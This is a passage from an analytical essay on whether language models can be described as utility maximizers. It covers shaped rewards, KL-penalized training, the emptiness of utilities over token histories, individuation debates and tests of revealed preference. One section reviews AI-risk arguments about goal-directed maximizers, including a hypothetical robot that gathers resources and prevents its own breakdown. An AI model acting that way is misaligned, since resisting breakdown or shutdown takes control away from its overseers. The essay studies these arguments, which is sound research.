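The totals for the whole replies are 1.386 for "Yes END" and 0 for "No END", so "Yes END" ranks higher, although "No" seems to rank higher on the first token alone.

### Shaping, foresight and the size of β

The score of 3 was arbitrary. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it moves reward from one token to the next. This is the potential-based shaping that also left deterministic policies unchanged. We can see the general pattern by writing the reward in terms of the policy:

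r(h, a) = β log π(a | h) + V(h) − V(h + a)

When we add up the rewards over a reply, the intermediate V terms cancel, leaving β times the log-probability of the reply plus V for the prompt. Every choice of scores therefore gives the replies to a prompt the same utilities, apart from a constant. If we use β times the log-probabilities as the scores, V is zero everywhere, and we get back the reward from the entropy proof.

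This last choice is also the most convenient when the conversation includes a user. At the end of the model's turn, the Bellman equation must use the average of V over the user's possible messages, so a reward calculated from raw scores depends on how users behave. If V is zero everywhere, that average is also zero, and the reward is the same for all users.

The choice of scores also bears on whether a model looks ahead. Blondel and colleagues start with an energy-based model, which scores complete replies and gives each one a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. They turn it into a next-token policy by adding to each token's reward the soft value of everything that could follow. They conclude that next-token models can, in principle, look ahead. The plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* on its conference page goes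 further, saying that a model that predicts perfectly is "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance".

This conclusion is reasonable if someone specified the scores for complete replies beforehand, because the right probability for the first token then depends on all the possible continuations. It doesn't follow if we derive the reward from the policy, because we can then choose the version in which V is zero everywhere and each token's probability depends only on its own reward. Both descriptions fit any model, so neither is evidence that a particular network plans.

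Converting a policy into a reward also takes far less computation than converting a reward into a policy. According to Blondel and colleagues, the computation grows in proportion to the vocabulary size times the reply length in the first case, and as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the reply length in the second. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens and replies of one hundred tokens, these quantities are about a million and 10^400. Writing down a utility function for an existing model is therefore easy, but calculating the model that suits a given utility function is infeasible, so developers have to approximate it through training.

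Blondel and colleagues checked their theory on synthetic language models small enough for exact calculation. They trained a next-token model and an energy-based model on the same data. Both converged to the same minimum loss, and their scores agreed after conversion. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how closely a large network approaches the ideal. They also show that the divergence between the actual and ideal distributions over replies is at most twice the maximum length times the largest error in any score, a bound that is weak for long texts. With a maximum length of 100 and errors of up to 0.01, the bound is 2, which allows the probabilities of replies to be off by a typical factor of about 7.

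A model that samples in proportion to exponentiated utilities may also behave quite differently from one that picks the best reply. Rafailov and colleagues took models trained to summarize Reddit posts and generated summaries with beam search, which looks for the most probable text by extending several candidates in parallel. For these models, the most probable summary is also the one with the highest sum of reward and log-probability under the reference model. Keeping five candidates instead of one improved the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10 to 15%. With more candidates, the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long.

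The policy doesn't determine β either. If we double β and all the rewards, the policy stays the same, so the gap in reward between "Yes END" and "No END" is 1.386 at β = 1 and 13.86 at β = 10. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), which uses λ for β, gives the energy of an action as −Q/λ, so only the ratio of Q to λ matters. When the toy model's temperature falls to 0.5 and "Yes" rises to 94%, its choices fit a preference that has doubled in strength and randomness that has become half as valuable equally well.

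### Penalties for departing from a reference model

When developers train chat models by reinforcement learning, they usually penalize departures from a fixed reference model π_ref, which is often the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π′ / π_ref) over the tokens that the trained policy π′ writes. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, derive the unique best policy under this penalty for a given reward on complete replies. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. They emphasize that this follows from the objective, whichever training algorithm a developer uses.

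To make a given policy π optimal, we set the reward to

r(h, a) = β log(π(a | h) / π_ref(a | h))

When we subtract the rival's penalty from its expected reward, the reference probabilities cancel. This leaves the same expression as in the entropy proof, so π scores 0 and every rival scores at most 0. The proof works for any reference model that gives a positive probability to every token π may write.

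A token's reward now depends on how much more often the model writes it than the reference model does. Here are the rewards for the same 0.8/0.2 toy model against three references, with β = 1:

| Reference probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | Reward for "Yes" | Reward for "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.118 | 0.693 |

The model "prefers" Yes relative to the first reference, is indifferent relative to the second, and "prefers" No relative to the third. But it writes "Yes" four times as often as "No" in all three cases.

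*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) offers an interpretation that doesn't involve preferences. It treats the reference model as a prior and the optimal policy as the posterior after learning that some event, which we can think of as success, has occurred. Suppose the reference model writes "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" otherwise, and "No" is 2.25 times as likely to succeed. Then there are 22.5 successes with "No" for every 90 with "Yes", so 80% of the successful replies are "Yes" and 20% are "No". A positive reward for "No" means that writing it raises the chance of success. "Yes" is still more common because the reference model writes it so much more often.

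The log ratio is also the implied reward in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. How well such rewards predict human judgments is an empirical question. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, after shaping, every reward function for tokens takes this form for some policy.

If we can choose any reference, we can even fix the utilities first. We pick any finite utilities for the possible replies to a prompt, multiply the model's probability for each reply by exp(−utility / β), and rescale the results to add up to 1. As Blondel and colleagues explain, the chain rule of probability turns any such distribution over replies into a next-token policy, which we can use as the reference. The original model is then soft-optimal for the utilities we chose. To make "No END" better than "Yes END" by 5 points at β = 1, we need a reference that writes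 "Yes" about 99.8% of the time.

A developer who trained the model knows which reference and β the training used, and so has much less freedom in choosing them. If training reached the exact optimum, the log ratio recovers the training reward for each prompt, up to shaping and a constant. In practice, training only approximates the optimum, and sampling at a different temperature also changes the ratio. An outsider who has only the finished model must choose a reference, and in the toy model that choice determines the "preferred" answer.

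## Why a utility over histories rules out no behaviour

The proofs for deterministic and sampled models supply a utility function for every possible table. The claim that a particular model maximizes some utility over histories is therefore vacuous, because it doesn't narrow down what the model will do. This is possible because a policy's choices conflict only if it picks x over y in one place and y over x in another, or if a longer series of its choices forms a cycle. Both require some option to be available in more than one choice, which almost never happens with token histories.

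### One token at a time

After a history h, a model's menu is the set of options it can choose from, each consisting of h followed by one possible token. The menus of different histories have no option in common, because deleting the last token of an option leaves the history whose menu it belongs to.

The 1s and 0s in Shah's function can never contradict each other, because each is assigned to an option that is on only one menu. The toy model's four free choices involve 16 different options, so all 256 deterministic policies are free of contradictions.

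Although a ranking of histories fits every model, a ranking of bare tokens, without the history before them, would fit almost none. The toy model writes "Yes" when it could have written END, and one step later it writes END when it could have written "Yes". No strict preference between the two tokens fits both choices, and the same is true for any model that writes a word and later stops.

### Finished transcripts

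Each token also narrows the set of transcripts that can result, so we can instead define the menu after a history as all the transcripts that begin with it. We assume for now that the model writes everything after the prompt. In the toy model, 13 transcripts are possible at the start, four after "Yes" and four after "very". The four that begin with "Yes" are also among the 13, so an option can now be on more than one menu.

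Any two of these menus are either disjoint or nested, meaning that one contains the other. If they share a transcript, that transcript begins with both h and h′, so the longer history begins with the shorter one. Every transcript that begins with the longer history therefore begins with the shorter one too.

A deterministic policy never makes contradictory choices from nested menus. A diner who orders the fish from the full menu, and then the chicken from a shorter menu that still has the fish, seems to have reversed a preference. To see why the policy can't do this, suppose that after h it would go on to produce the transcript t, and that t is still available after the longer history h′. Then t begins with h′, so the policy passes through h′ on the way from h to t. Starting from h′, it looks up the same rows of the table and arrives at t again.

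Longer circles are impossible too. Suppose the policy picks transcript 1 over transcript 2 after some history, 2 over 3 after another, and so on until it picks the last one over 1. Neighbouring menus in this circle share a transcript, so they are nested, and the largest menu therefore contains all the others. Let t be the transcript the policy picks from the largest menu. The circle requires the policy to pick another transcript over t from a different menu. But that menu lies inside the largest one and contains t, so the policy picks t there as well, which is a contradiction.

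The original toy policy ranks "Yes END" above the 12 other transcripts, "No END" above the three others that begin with "No", and "very END" above the three others that begin with "very". This determines the order of only 18 of the 78 pairs of transcripts.

The penalty utility from the deterministic proof also covers conversations with a user, where the model chooses between lotteries over transcripts. The choices of a sampled model are also consistent if we count every transcript it may produce as acceptable, because when it can reach history h′ from history h, the transcripts it may produce after h′ are exactly those it might have produced after h that are still available.

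### Three chats that look like a cycle

Suppose a chat model always recommends whichever means of transport the user mentions first. Three users each ask it to choose between two ways of getting to work:

| Question | Reply | Preference over answers | Preference over histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train or bus? | Train | train above bus | "Train or bus? Train" above "Train or bus? Bus" |
| Bus or bicycle? | Bus | bus above bicycle | "Bus or bicycle? Bus" above "Bus or bicycle? Bicycle" |
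| Bicycle or train? | Bicycle | bicycle above train | "Bicycle or train? Bicycle" above "Bicycle or train? Train" |

The preferences over answers form a cycle, so no ranking of train, bus and bicycle fits them. The preferences over histories involve six different histories, each of which appears in only one row. Assigning a utility of 1 to the three histories with the model's replies and 0 to the other three fits all the choices.

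If a model is asked to choose between each pair of three answers, its replies can form eight patterns. Leaving ties aside, six of these fit a ranking of the answers, and the other two are cycles, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse. With ten means of transport, there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3,628,800, or roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking. Finding that a model's replies fit a ranking of the ten would therefore be a substantial discovery, but all 35 trillion patterns fit a ranking of histories.

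Asking the questions in a single conversation doesn't reveal inconsistent preferences over histories. If a user repeats "Train or bus?" after several other messages, the history is now longer, so a model that switches its answer to "Bus" hasn't reversed any preference over histories. It could cycle through the same choices forever, even paying a little each time, and still maximize a utility over histories.

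### Nothing about the next prompt

If a model recommends the train over the bus and the bus over the bicycle, a utility function over answers implies that it will recommend the train over the bicycle, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. A utility function over histories implies nothing about that third choice, because the new question leads to histories that none of the earlier choices involved.

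Suppose we have observed a deterministic model in a million conversations and built an indicator or penalty utility that fits them all. For a prompt that didn't occur in any of them, we still have to decide which first token gets the highest score. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens, there are ten thousand choices, and all of them fit the evidence equally well. We would have to run the model on the prompt to find out which one is right.

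The utility function also doesn't shorten the description of the model's choices. Shah described such shortening as the real use of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. A list of someone's choices between every two of ten outcomes has 45 entries, while a ranking of the outcomes has ten. With lotteries over those outcomes, the number of possible choices is infinite, but ten utilities are still enough to work them all out. The description is shorter because each outcome appears in many choices. If utility can depend on the exact history, each choice of a token needs its own entry, and the utility function restates the policy's table in other numbers.

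### From maximizing to having goals

One argument that advanced AI is dangerous has two steps. First, a system much more intelligent than people would notice any exploitable inconsistency in its choices before they did, so to them it would look like an expected utility maximizer. Second, a powerful maximizer with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Shah's 2018 argument targets the second step. Every behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so being able to represent a system as a maximizer doesn't show that it has goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) sets out the same inference and notes that it holds for any definition of "goal-directed" that excludes some behaviour.

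Shah's example is a robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors. Nothing in the robot calculates utilities, but like Grace's twitching creature, it maximizes a function that rewards whatever it actually does, as Ronny Fernandez explains in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. A robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would be different. It might gather resources and prevent its own breakdown, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous if it were intelligent enough. When the random robot breaks down, it stops, and the utility function that fits it assigns its utility of 1 to a history in which the robot breaks down at that moment.

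Shah argued that an intelligent version of the random robot is possible in principle, replying to the objection that the robot is stupid and only intelligent systems matter here. The intelligent version could contain machinery that accurately predicts how the world would respond to each action but has no influence on which action the robot takes. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a thing, but pointed out that this objection relies on facts about the people who build AI systems, not on a theorem about utility.

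The worry about slightly wrong utility functions likewise depends on which functions we consider. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, changing a single entry so that a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe gets 1 makes the function slightly wrong, but it won't lead to a catastrophe. An error about a broad concept, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality, could do much more harm. Functions built from such concepts are a small, special subset of all functions over histories.

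Fernandez accepts Shah's inference but thinks it leaves out something important. In his view, if modelling a system as a maximizer is a good idea, and not merely possible, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. His claim needs a standard for when such a model is a good one, for instance that it is simpler than a list of the system's actions.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that Shah had refuted a claim his opponents never meant to make. On her reading, they already assumed that the agents had goals, and used the theorems to argue that such agents must maximize expected utility, which makes expected utility the right mathematics for studying them. Kosoy agreed that the theorems don't establish goals, and that the claim is vacuous without further constraints. But she concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions under which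 to study goal-directed agents, because she considers such agents both the main source of danger from AI and the most straightforward defence against it.

Shah replied to such objections that he had missed the point on purpose. He was claiming that the arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions rather than provable theorems, not that they are wrong. The theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should think, but readers of the earlier literature came to believe that they prove more, whatever its writers intended. Shah also told Kosoy that he no longer thought, if he ever had, that people should do without goal-directed AI altogether.

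The two positions are compatible, because Kosoy infers a utility function from goals and Shah denies only the reverse inference. Applying the theorems to a chat model in Kosoy's way therefore requires some other reason to think that the model has goals. A further exchange in 2026 was about whether training provides one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly observe that expected utility theory fits even an "agent" that does nothing, and that stronger results usually require further assumptions, such as limits on the utility functions an agent may have.

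AI Impacts also describes a reason to expect goals that doesn't depend on the theorems alone. Its example is a creature that wants red and blue balls, but is inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue ones or fifteen. The theorems alone would allow it to become more consistent either by settling on twelve or by acquiring a desire for one exact sequence of trades. Settling on twelve is more likely, and the creature would then waste less and pursue balls more effectively. For this to happen, it must notice the inconsistency, lose enough by it to care, want to remove it and be able to change its own preferences. AI Impacts considers this pressure to become consistent likely for systems that already have something like ordinary preferences, but leaves open how strong it is.

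### Choices that depend on the menu

Economists and philosophers encountered the same difficulty before it arose for language models. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss Sen's example of a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. The guest's choice between an apple and nothing therefore depends on whether a second apple is available. This violates a requirement that deterministic policies always satisfy on nested menus, but the guest is not being unreasonable.

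In the other example, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The menu gives them information about the house. They prefer tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. A single ranking fits their choices once we treat the two kinds of tea as separate outcomes. A chat model can learn from its menu in the same way, because the options a user includes reveal something about the user's circumstances.

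Bossert and Suzumura propose a formal way to handle cases like the apple. They represent a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option that one may not take from it. A preference relation then fits the choices if each chosen option is at least as good as every permitted option on the same menu. "Don't take the last apple" forbids taking the apple from the menu with one apple, which makes the guest's choices consistent.

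This repair constrains behaviour only if we know the norm in advance. If we can write the norm after seeing the choices, we can forbid every option the chooser didn't take. The chosen options are then the only permitted ones, so complete indifference between options is consistent with any behaviour. Bossert and Suzumura take the norm as given and prove which choices a preference relation can explain under it. They don't recommend arbitrary norms.

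In a later chapter, *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?* (1996), Sen allowed that economists still have pragmatic reasons to use consistency conditions, even though any defence of these conditions needs an external reference.

Using token histories removes Sen's problem, but it also removes any chance of finding an inconsistency. The menu is normally part of the prompt, and every history includes the prompt, so "nothing, when there was one apple" and "nothing, when there were two" are different options, whether or not anyone cares about the difference.

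### When two options count as different

Philosophers call the practice of splitting one option into several "fine individuation". John Broome examined it in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In this debate, a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Broome asked whether this addition has any content.

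His example is Maurice, whose story Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But when he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. This looks like a circle. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. His ranking, from best to worst, is then:

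1. home, when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, when the alternative was mountaineering

If we may always split an option into more finely described ones, we can remove any circle of preferences, so a ban on such circles rules nothing out. Broome called this the emptiness problem and considered two remedies. The first is a principle of individuation: two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is a requirement of indifference: we may split outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between two of them unless the difference justifies a preference.

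Both remedies lead to the same conclusion about Maurice. If the fear of looking like a coward doesn't justify a preference, the two ways of staying at home are either the same outcome or equally good, and his choices are circular again. If the fear does justify a preference, his choices are consistent. Both remedies require someone to judge which reasons are good, and Broome argued that a Humean can't accept this, because it makes some individual preferences irrational. He concluded that a moderate Humean must either give up Humeanism or admit that rationality doesn't constrain "practical" preferences, which are preferences between options a person could have to choose between.

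James Dreier, who wanted to defend the Humean view, wrote in *Rational preference* (1996) that fine individuation "threatens to trivialize the axioms". He observed that someone who picks X over Y on one occasion, Y over Z on another and Z over X on a third has not revealed circular preferences, because an option on one occasion is never exactly the same as an option on another. The same applies to the three chats about transport, except that here we can prove that the options differ by comparing the token sequences.

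Dreier's remedy is to ask the person. Maurice can never face a choice between mountaineering and "home, when the alternative was Rome", but he can say which he would prefer. If he prefers that way of staying at home to mountaineering, he cares about what the alternative was, and his choices are rational, however unusual his reason. If he hadn't noticed that his choices were circular, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational.

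Mamou objects that this test can give the wrong result in both directions. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She cares about the alternative to Rome, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home even when the alternative to home was Rome. She fails the test, although her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Another character, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she happens to have the preference the test requires. She passes, but that preference doesn't explain her choices.

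One could instead ask about every imaginary pair, but this soon gets demanding. Suppose Maurice is offered three options two at a time, and each option's description includes the alternative. There are then six described options and 15 pairs of them, only three of which he could face. With ten options, there are 4,005 pairs, and he could face only 45. Mamou thinks decision theory can't settle the matter by itself, since it assumes that the description of a choice already contains everything relevant to the agent. He argues for a separate theory of how agents represent their options.

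### Prompts that differ only in wording

A model that always recommends the option mentioned first replies "Train" to "Train or bus?" and "Bus" to "Bus or train?". A utility function over histories can assign 1 to each of these replies and 0 to the alternatives, so recommending the train has higher utility than recommending the bus in the first conversation and lower utility in the second.

Under Broome's principle of individuation, we ask whether the order of the words makes it rational to prefer a different answer. If it doesn't, recommending the train is the same outcome in both conversations, and the model has contradicted itself. The requirement of indifference leads to the same result. Recommending the train must have the same utility in both conversations, and so must recommending the bus, but the model's replies require the train to be better than the bus in one conversation and worse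 in the other.

The model's choices could still be those of a maximizer if the train and the bus are equally good, because a maximizer may break ties by any rule, including the order of the options. We can test this by slightly improving one option. Suppose the model still recommends the bus when asked "Bus, or train with free coffee?". For a maximizer, the bus is then at least as good as the train with coffee. If the coffee makes the train strictly better, the bus must also be better than the train without coffee, so a maximizer wouldn't reply "Train" to "Train or bus?". This argument assumes that free coffee is an improvement, which is the kind of external information about values that Sen thought indispensable.

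Word order may also matter. People may tend to mention their favourite first, in which case "Train or bus?" is evidence that the user would rather take the train. Like the cocaine in Sen's example, the order then gives a model meant to suit the user a reason to answer differently. Other changes of wording clearly matter, since "Is the shop open?" and "Is the shop closed?" differ by one word, and a truthful model must reply "Yes" to one and "No" to the other. An extra space at the end of the question also produces a new history, but it almost never gives anyone a reason to want a different answer. Broome's remedies deal easily with the space and the shop, but whether the order of the options matters is left to someone's judgment about what users mean.

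Dreier's remedy has a different problem. We can ask the model whether the order of the options matters to it, but this question is a new prompt, and the reply is another choice of tokens with its own utility. Nothing in a utility function over histories connects that reply to what the model said about trains and buses. The reply may also depend on the wording. A model that always picks the first alternative will say that the order matters if we ask "Does the order matter to you, or not?" and that it is irrelevant if we ask "Is the order irrelevant to you, or does it matter?" To apply Dreier's test, we would therefore already have to know which phrasings count as the same question.

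*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* proposes the less conventional solution of rejecting finer individuation and accepting that the requirements of rationality are not universal. For chat models, this could mean requiring a consistent ranking when users ask for the cheapest way to get to work, but not when the politeness of a choice depends on the other options. For each task, someone would have to decide before seeing the replies whether the order of the options should be allowed to affect the choice. If it should not, and no two options are equally good, the first-mention model's choices are inconsistent on all 45 pairs of the ten means of transport.

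## Which definitions of an outcome make coherence testable

Before we can test whether a chat model's choices are coherent, we have to decide which of its histories lead to the same outcome. An outcome map does this by assigning an outcome to every transcript. The utility function may then depend only on the outcome:

utility of a transcript = u(outcome of the transcript)

Broome's principle of individuation is one rule for drawing up such a map.

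A coherence claim is testable when different prompts offer the same outcomes and those outcomes differ in value. If every transcript is its own outcome, every policy passes because the map from transcripts to outcomes restricts nothing. Every policy also passes if all transcripts share one outcome, because they all get the same utility, so a coarser map doesn't always make a stricter test.

### Counting the patterns that a ranking rules out

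We can draw a dot for each outcome and a line between two dots for every question that offers a choice between them. Each answer turns a line into an arrow from the option the model picks to the one it rejects. Ignoring ties, the answers fit a ranking exactly when no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Such a route is possible only if the lines form a closed loop, so without a loop the claim that the model is coherent is vacuous. With a loop, some possible answers would contradict it. Two questions about the same two outcomes are enough to make a loop. With token histories, every question has its own pair of dots, so there are no loops and the claim can't be tested.

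Suppose there are five outcomes, A to E. The questions "A or B?", "B or C?", "C or D?" and "D or E?" have 16 possible patterns of answers, each of which fits some ranking. Adding "E or A?" gives 32 patterns, 2 of which are cycles that no ranking fits. Asking about all ten pairs gives 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 fit a ranking, one for each way of ordering the five outcomes.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share that fit |
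|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

The last column is also the probability that a model passes by tossing a coin for every answer. Real models don't answer at random, and a model can pass easily by following an arbitrary rule. For example, a model that always recommends the option whose name comes first in the alphabet will rank any number of outcomes consistently.

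### Rewording, reordering and translation

Perhaps the least controversial restriction is to count an answer as the same outcome whatever the wording, order or language of the question. "Train or bus?" and "Bus or train?" then compare the same two outcomes. Asking about every pair of five outcomes in both orders takes 20 questions, which allow 1,048,576 patterns of answers. Still only 120 of these, or about 1 in 8,700, fit a ranking of the outcomes.

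The first-option model, which always picks the first option listed, fails this test on every pair. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, worked out what a chooser of this kind can be said to prefer. They call a chooser order-invariant if rearranging a list never changes the choice. The first-option model is not order-invariant, but it meets their other main condition, partition independence. This requires that splitting a list in two, choosing from each part and then choosing between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list.

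Rubinstein and Salant prove that a chooser is partition-independent if and only if it maximizes a ranking that may contain ties and, within each tied group, always picks the first option or always picks the last. The first-option model meets this condition with a ranking that ties all options, so its choices are consistent if we allow it to be indifferent between them.

Testers who shuffle the options can miss a model's habit of picking the first one. If each option comes first in half of the questions, the model picks each one 50% of the time, which looks like indifference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn about this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an audit of models that shop on a user's behalf, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives the same warning about models that choose between texts. Buecheler and colleagues' design can also distinguish this habit from indifference.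 They show a model two matched products, add a sales cue such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. As with the free coffee, an indifferent buyer would take the better offer, while a model that always picks the first option would stay at 50% at every price.

An option's position may affect a model's choice mostly when the options have similar utility. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found the effect concentrated in such choices, as we would expect if models used position to break ties.

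Order invariance rules out some sensible behaviour. Rubinstein and Salant mention search engines, where the order of the results contains information about their quality. They also discuss satisficing, in which someone takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. A satisficer treats all the satisfactory options as tied and all the unsatisfactory ones as tied. Stopping at the first satisfactory option saves the effort of examining the rest, but it makes the choice depend on the order.

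Translation has the same problem, because a question's language is evidence about who is asking. "What number do I call for an ambulance?" has different correct answers in Paris and Chicago, and a model that doesn't know where the user is may reasonably answer the French version with 15 and the English version with 911. These replies would count as a contradiction only if we had told the model where the user is.

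### One utility function for every context and persona

Developers and users often give a chat model a role. Suppose a model recommends the bicycle when prompted to play an environmental campaigner and the car when prompted to play a racing driver. If the outcome map does not depend on the role, these recommendations contradict each other.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing and training language models with theorems from economics. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within the batch, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. He does expect answers to agree across paraphrases. He would generate the formal choice problem first, describe it in several ways, and count any contradiction between the replies as a violation.

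With five outcomes and two roles, there are again 20 questions and 1,048,576 patterns. If each role may have its own ranking, 120 × 120 = 14,400 patterns fit, or about 1 in 73. If both roles must share a ranking, 120 patterns fit, or about 1 in 8,700.

The separate rankings can be tested only if we know in advance which role applies to which question. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) imagine an observer who knows what someone chose from every subset of some options, but not the context. The observer would first look for a single ranking that explains all the choices. If that fails, several rankings might work, but an observer who can decide afterwards which ranking applied can explain too much. For questions with two options, any ranking and its reverse can explain every answer, because one of them always places the model's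 choice higher.

Requiring one ranking across all contexts would also rule out ordinary helpfulness. A good travel adviser recommends the train to someone who is afraid of flying and the plane to someone in a hurry. Both recommendations could fit one ranking if we defined the outcome as "the user gets the journey that suits them", but then the outcome map has to include each user's needs. The tester must know these needs independently of the replies, or any recommendation could count as suitable.

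### Sampled answers and the Bradley–Terry model

If a sampled model recommends the train over the bus in 80% of conversations, a strict ranking makes the other 20% mistakes. We could test only the majority answers, but this would ignore the difference between 51% and 99%. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the rates themselves a meaning:

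probability of A over B = exp(u(A)) ÷ (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

This is the formula for Boltzmann rationality with two options, except that the utilities are assigned to answers, and each answer has the same utility in every question.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of picking A over B are exp(u(A) − u(B)), so odds multiply along a chain. If a language model picks A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If it also picks B over C 80% of the time, the odds of A over C must be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. A language model that picks A over C only 80% of the time has consistent majority preferences but doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

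The entropy proof gave every sampled model a utility function by assigning a separate number to each choice of token. Here, ten outcomes have 45 pairwise choice rates but only ten utilities, one of which we can set to zero, so nine numbers must account for all 45 rates. If each answer is a single token, the temperature hardly matters, because changing it raises all the odds to the same power. A model that fits at one temperature then fits at any other. As the temperature falls to zero, the choices only have to fit a ranking of the outcomes.

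The first-option model also passes this test if we shuffle the options and don't record their order. It then picks each outcome in every pair 50% of the time, which is what the formula gives when all the utilities are equal.

A model can also fail the test while being consistent within every conversation. For example, it might draw a complete ranking at random at the start of each conversation and then follow it. If it draws the order A, B, C with probability 60%, and C, A, B and B, C, A with probability 20% each, it prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, but A to C only 60% of the time. Other mixtures of rankings with the same first two rates can give any third rate from 60% to 100%. Even the figure of 94% depends on the formula's assumption that the randomness follows a Gumbel distribution. A normal distribution gives about 95% instead, and it would take more than a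 thousand samples to tell the two apart.

The Bradley–Terry formula seems too strict about small improvements. Suppose a language model picks the train over the bus 50% of the time, and picks the train with free coffee over the same train without it 99% of the time, because the coffee has no downside. The formula then requires the model to pick the train with coffee over the bus 99% of the time. Someone who finds trains and buses hard to compare could reasonably still pick the train with coffee close to 50% of the time.

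Choice rates near 100% are also hard to turn into utilities. In six conditions of Buecheler and colleagues' audit, each with a different sales cue, the option with the cue was chosen at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price premium that cancelled the cue's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Prices give a finer scale than choice rates, as long as price affects the model's choices.

### Choices from a budget

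We can give a model a budget and a list of prices and ask it to divide the money between goods, instead of asking it to pick one of two things. Each budget makes a huge number of bundles affordable, and the same bundle can be affordable at many different prices. If the outcome is the bundle, and prices matter only because they limit what the model can buy, the menus of affordable bundles overlap a great deal.

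Suppose a model has $12 to spend on train and bus rides in each of two problems:

| Problem | Price of a train ride | Price of a bus ride | Bundle the model buys | Cost of the other problem's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 train, 5 bus | $9 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 train, 2 bus | $9 |

In problem 1, the model could have bought the second bundle and still had $3 left for more rides, but it bought the first. In problem 2, it did the reverse. If more rides are better, each bundle must be better than the other, which is impossible.

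The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of problems. A chosen bundle is directly revealed preferred to every other bundle the model could have afforded in that problem. If a chain of such comparisons leads from bundle x to bundle y, then x must have cost at least the whole budget in the problem where the model bought y.

A theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967 shows that GARP is all we need to check. As Andrews presents it, three conditions are equivalent for any finite set of budget choices. The first is that the choices satisfy GARP. The second is that some continuous and concave utility function that increases with the amounts of the goods makes every chosen bundle the best affordable one. The third is that we can find a number u for each problem's bundle, and a positive number λ for each problem, such that for every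 two problems s and t

u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices in t − cost of bundle t at the prices in t)

λ(t) works like the value of one more dollar in problem t. In the example, the second bundle costs $3 less than the first at problem 1's prices, so its utility must be lower by at least 3λ(1). At problem 2's prices, the first bundle is $3 cheaper, so its utility must be lower by at least 3λ(2). These can't both be true. There would be no contradiction if the model had bought 2 train rides and 8 bus rides in problem 2, because that bundle costs $18 at problem 1's prices and the model couldn't have afforded it in problem 1.

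Complete indifference would still fit any budget choices if we allowed it. Afriat's theorem excludes it by assuming that for every bundle, some slightly different bundle is better. This assumption also excludes some reasonable preferences, such as those of a commuter who wants two train rides and nothing more.

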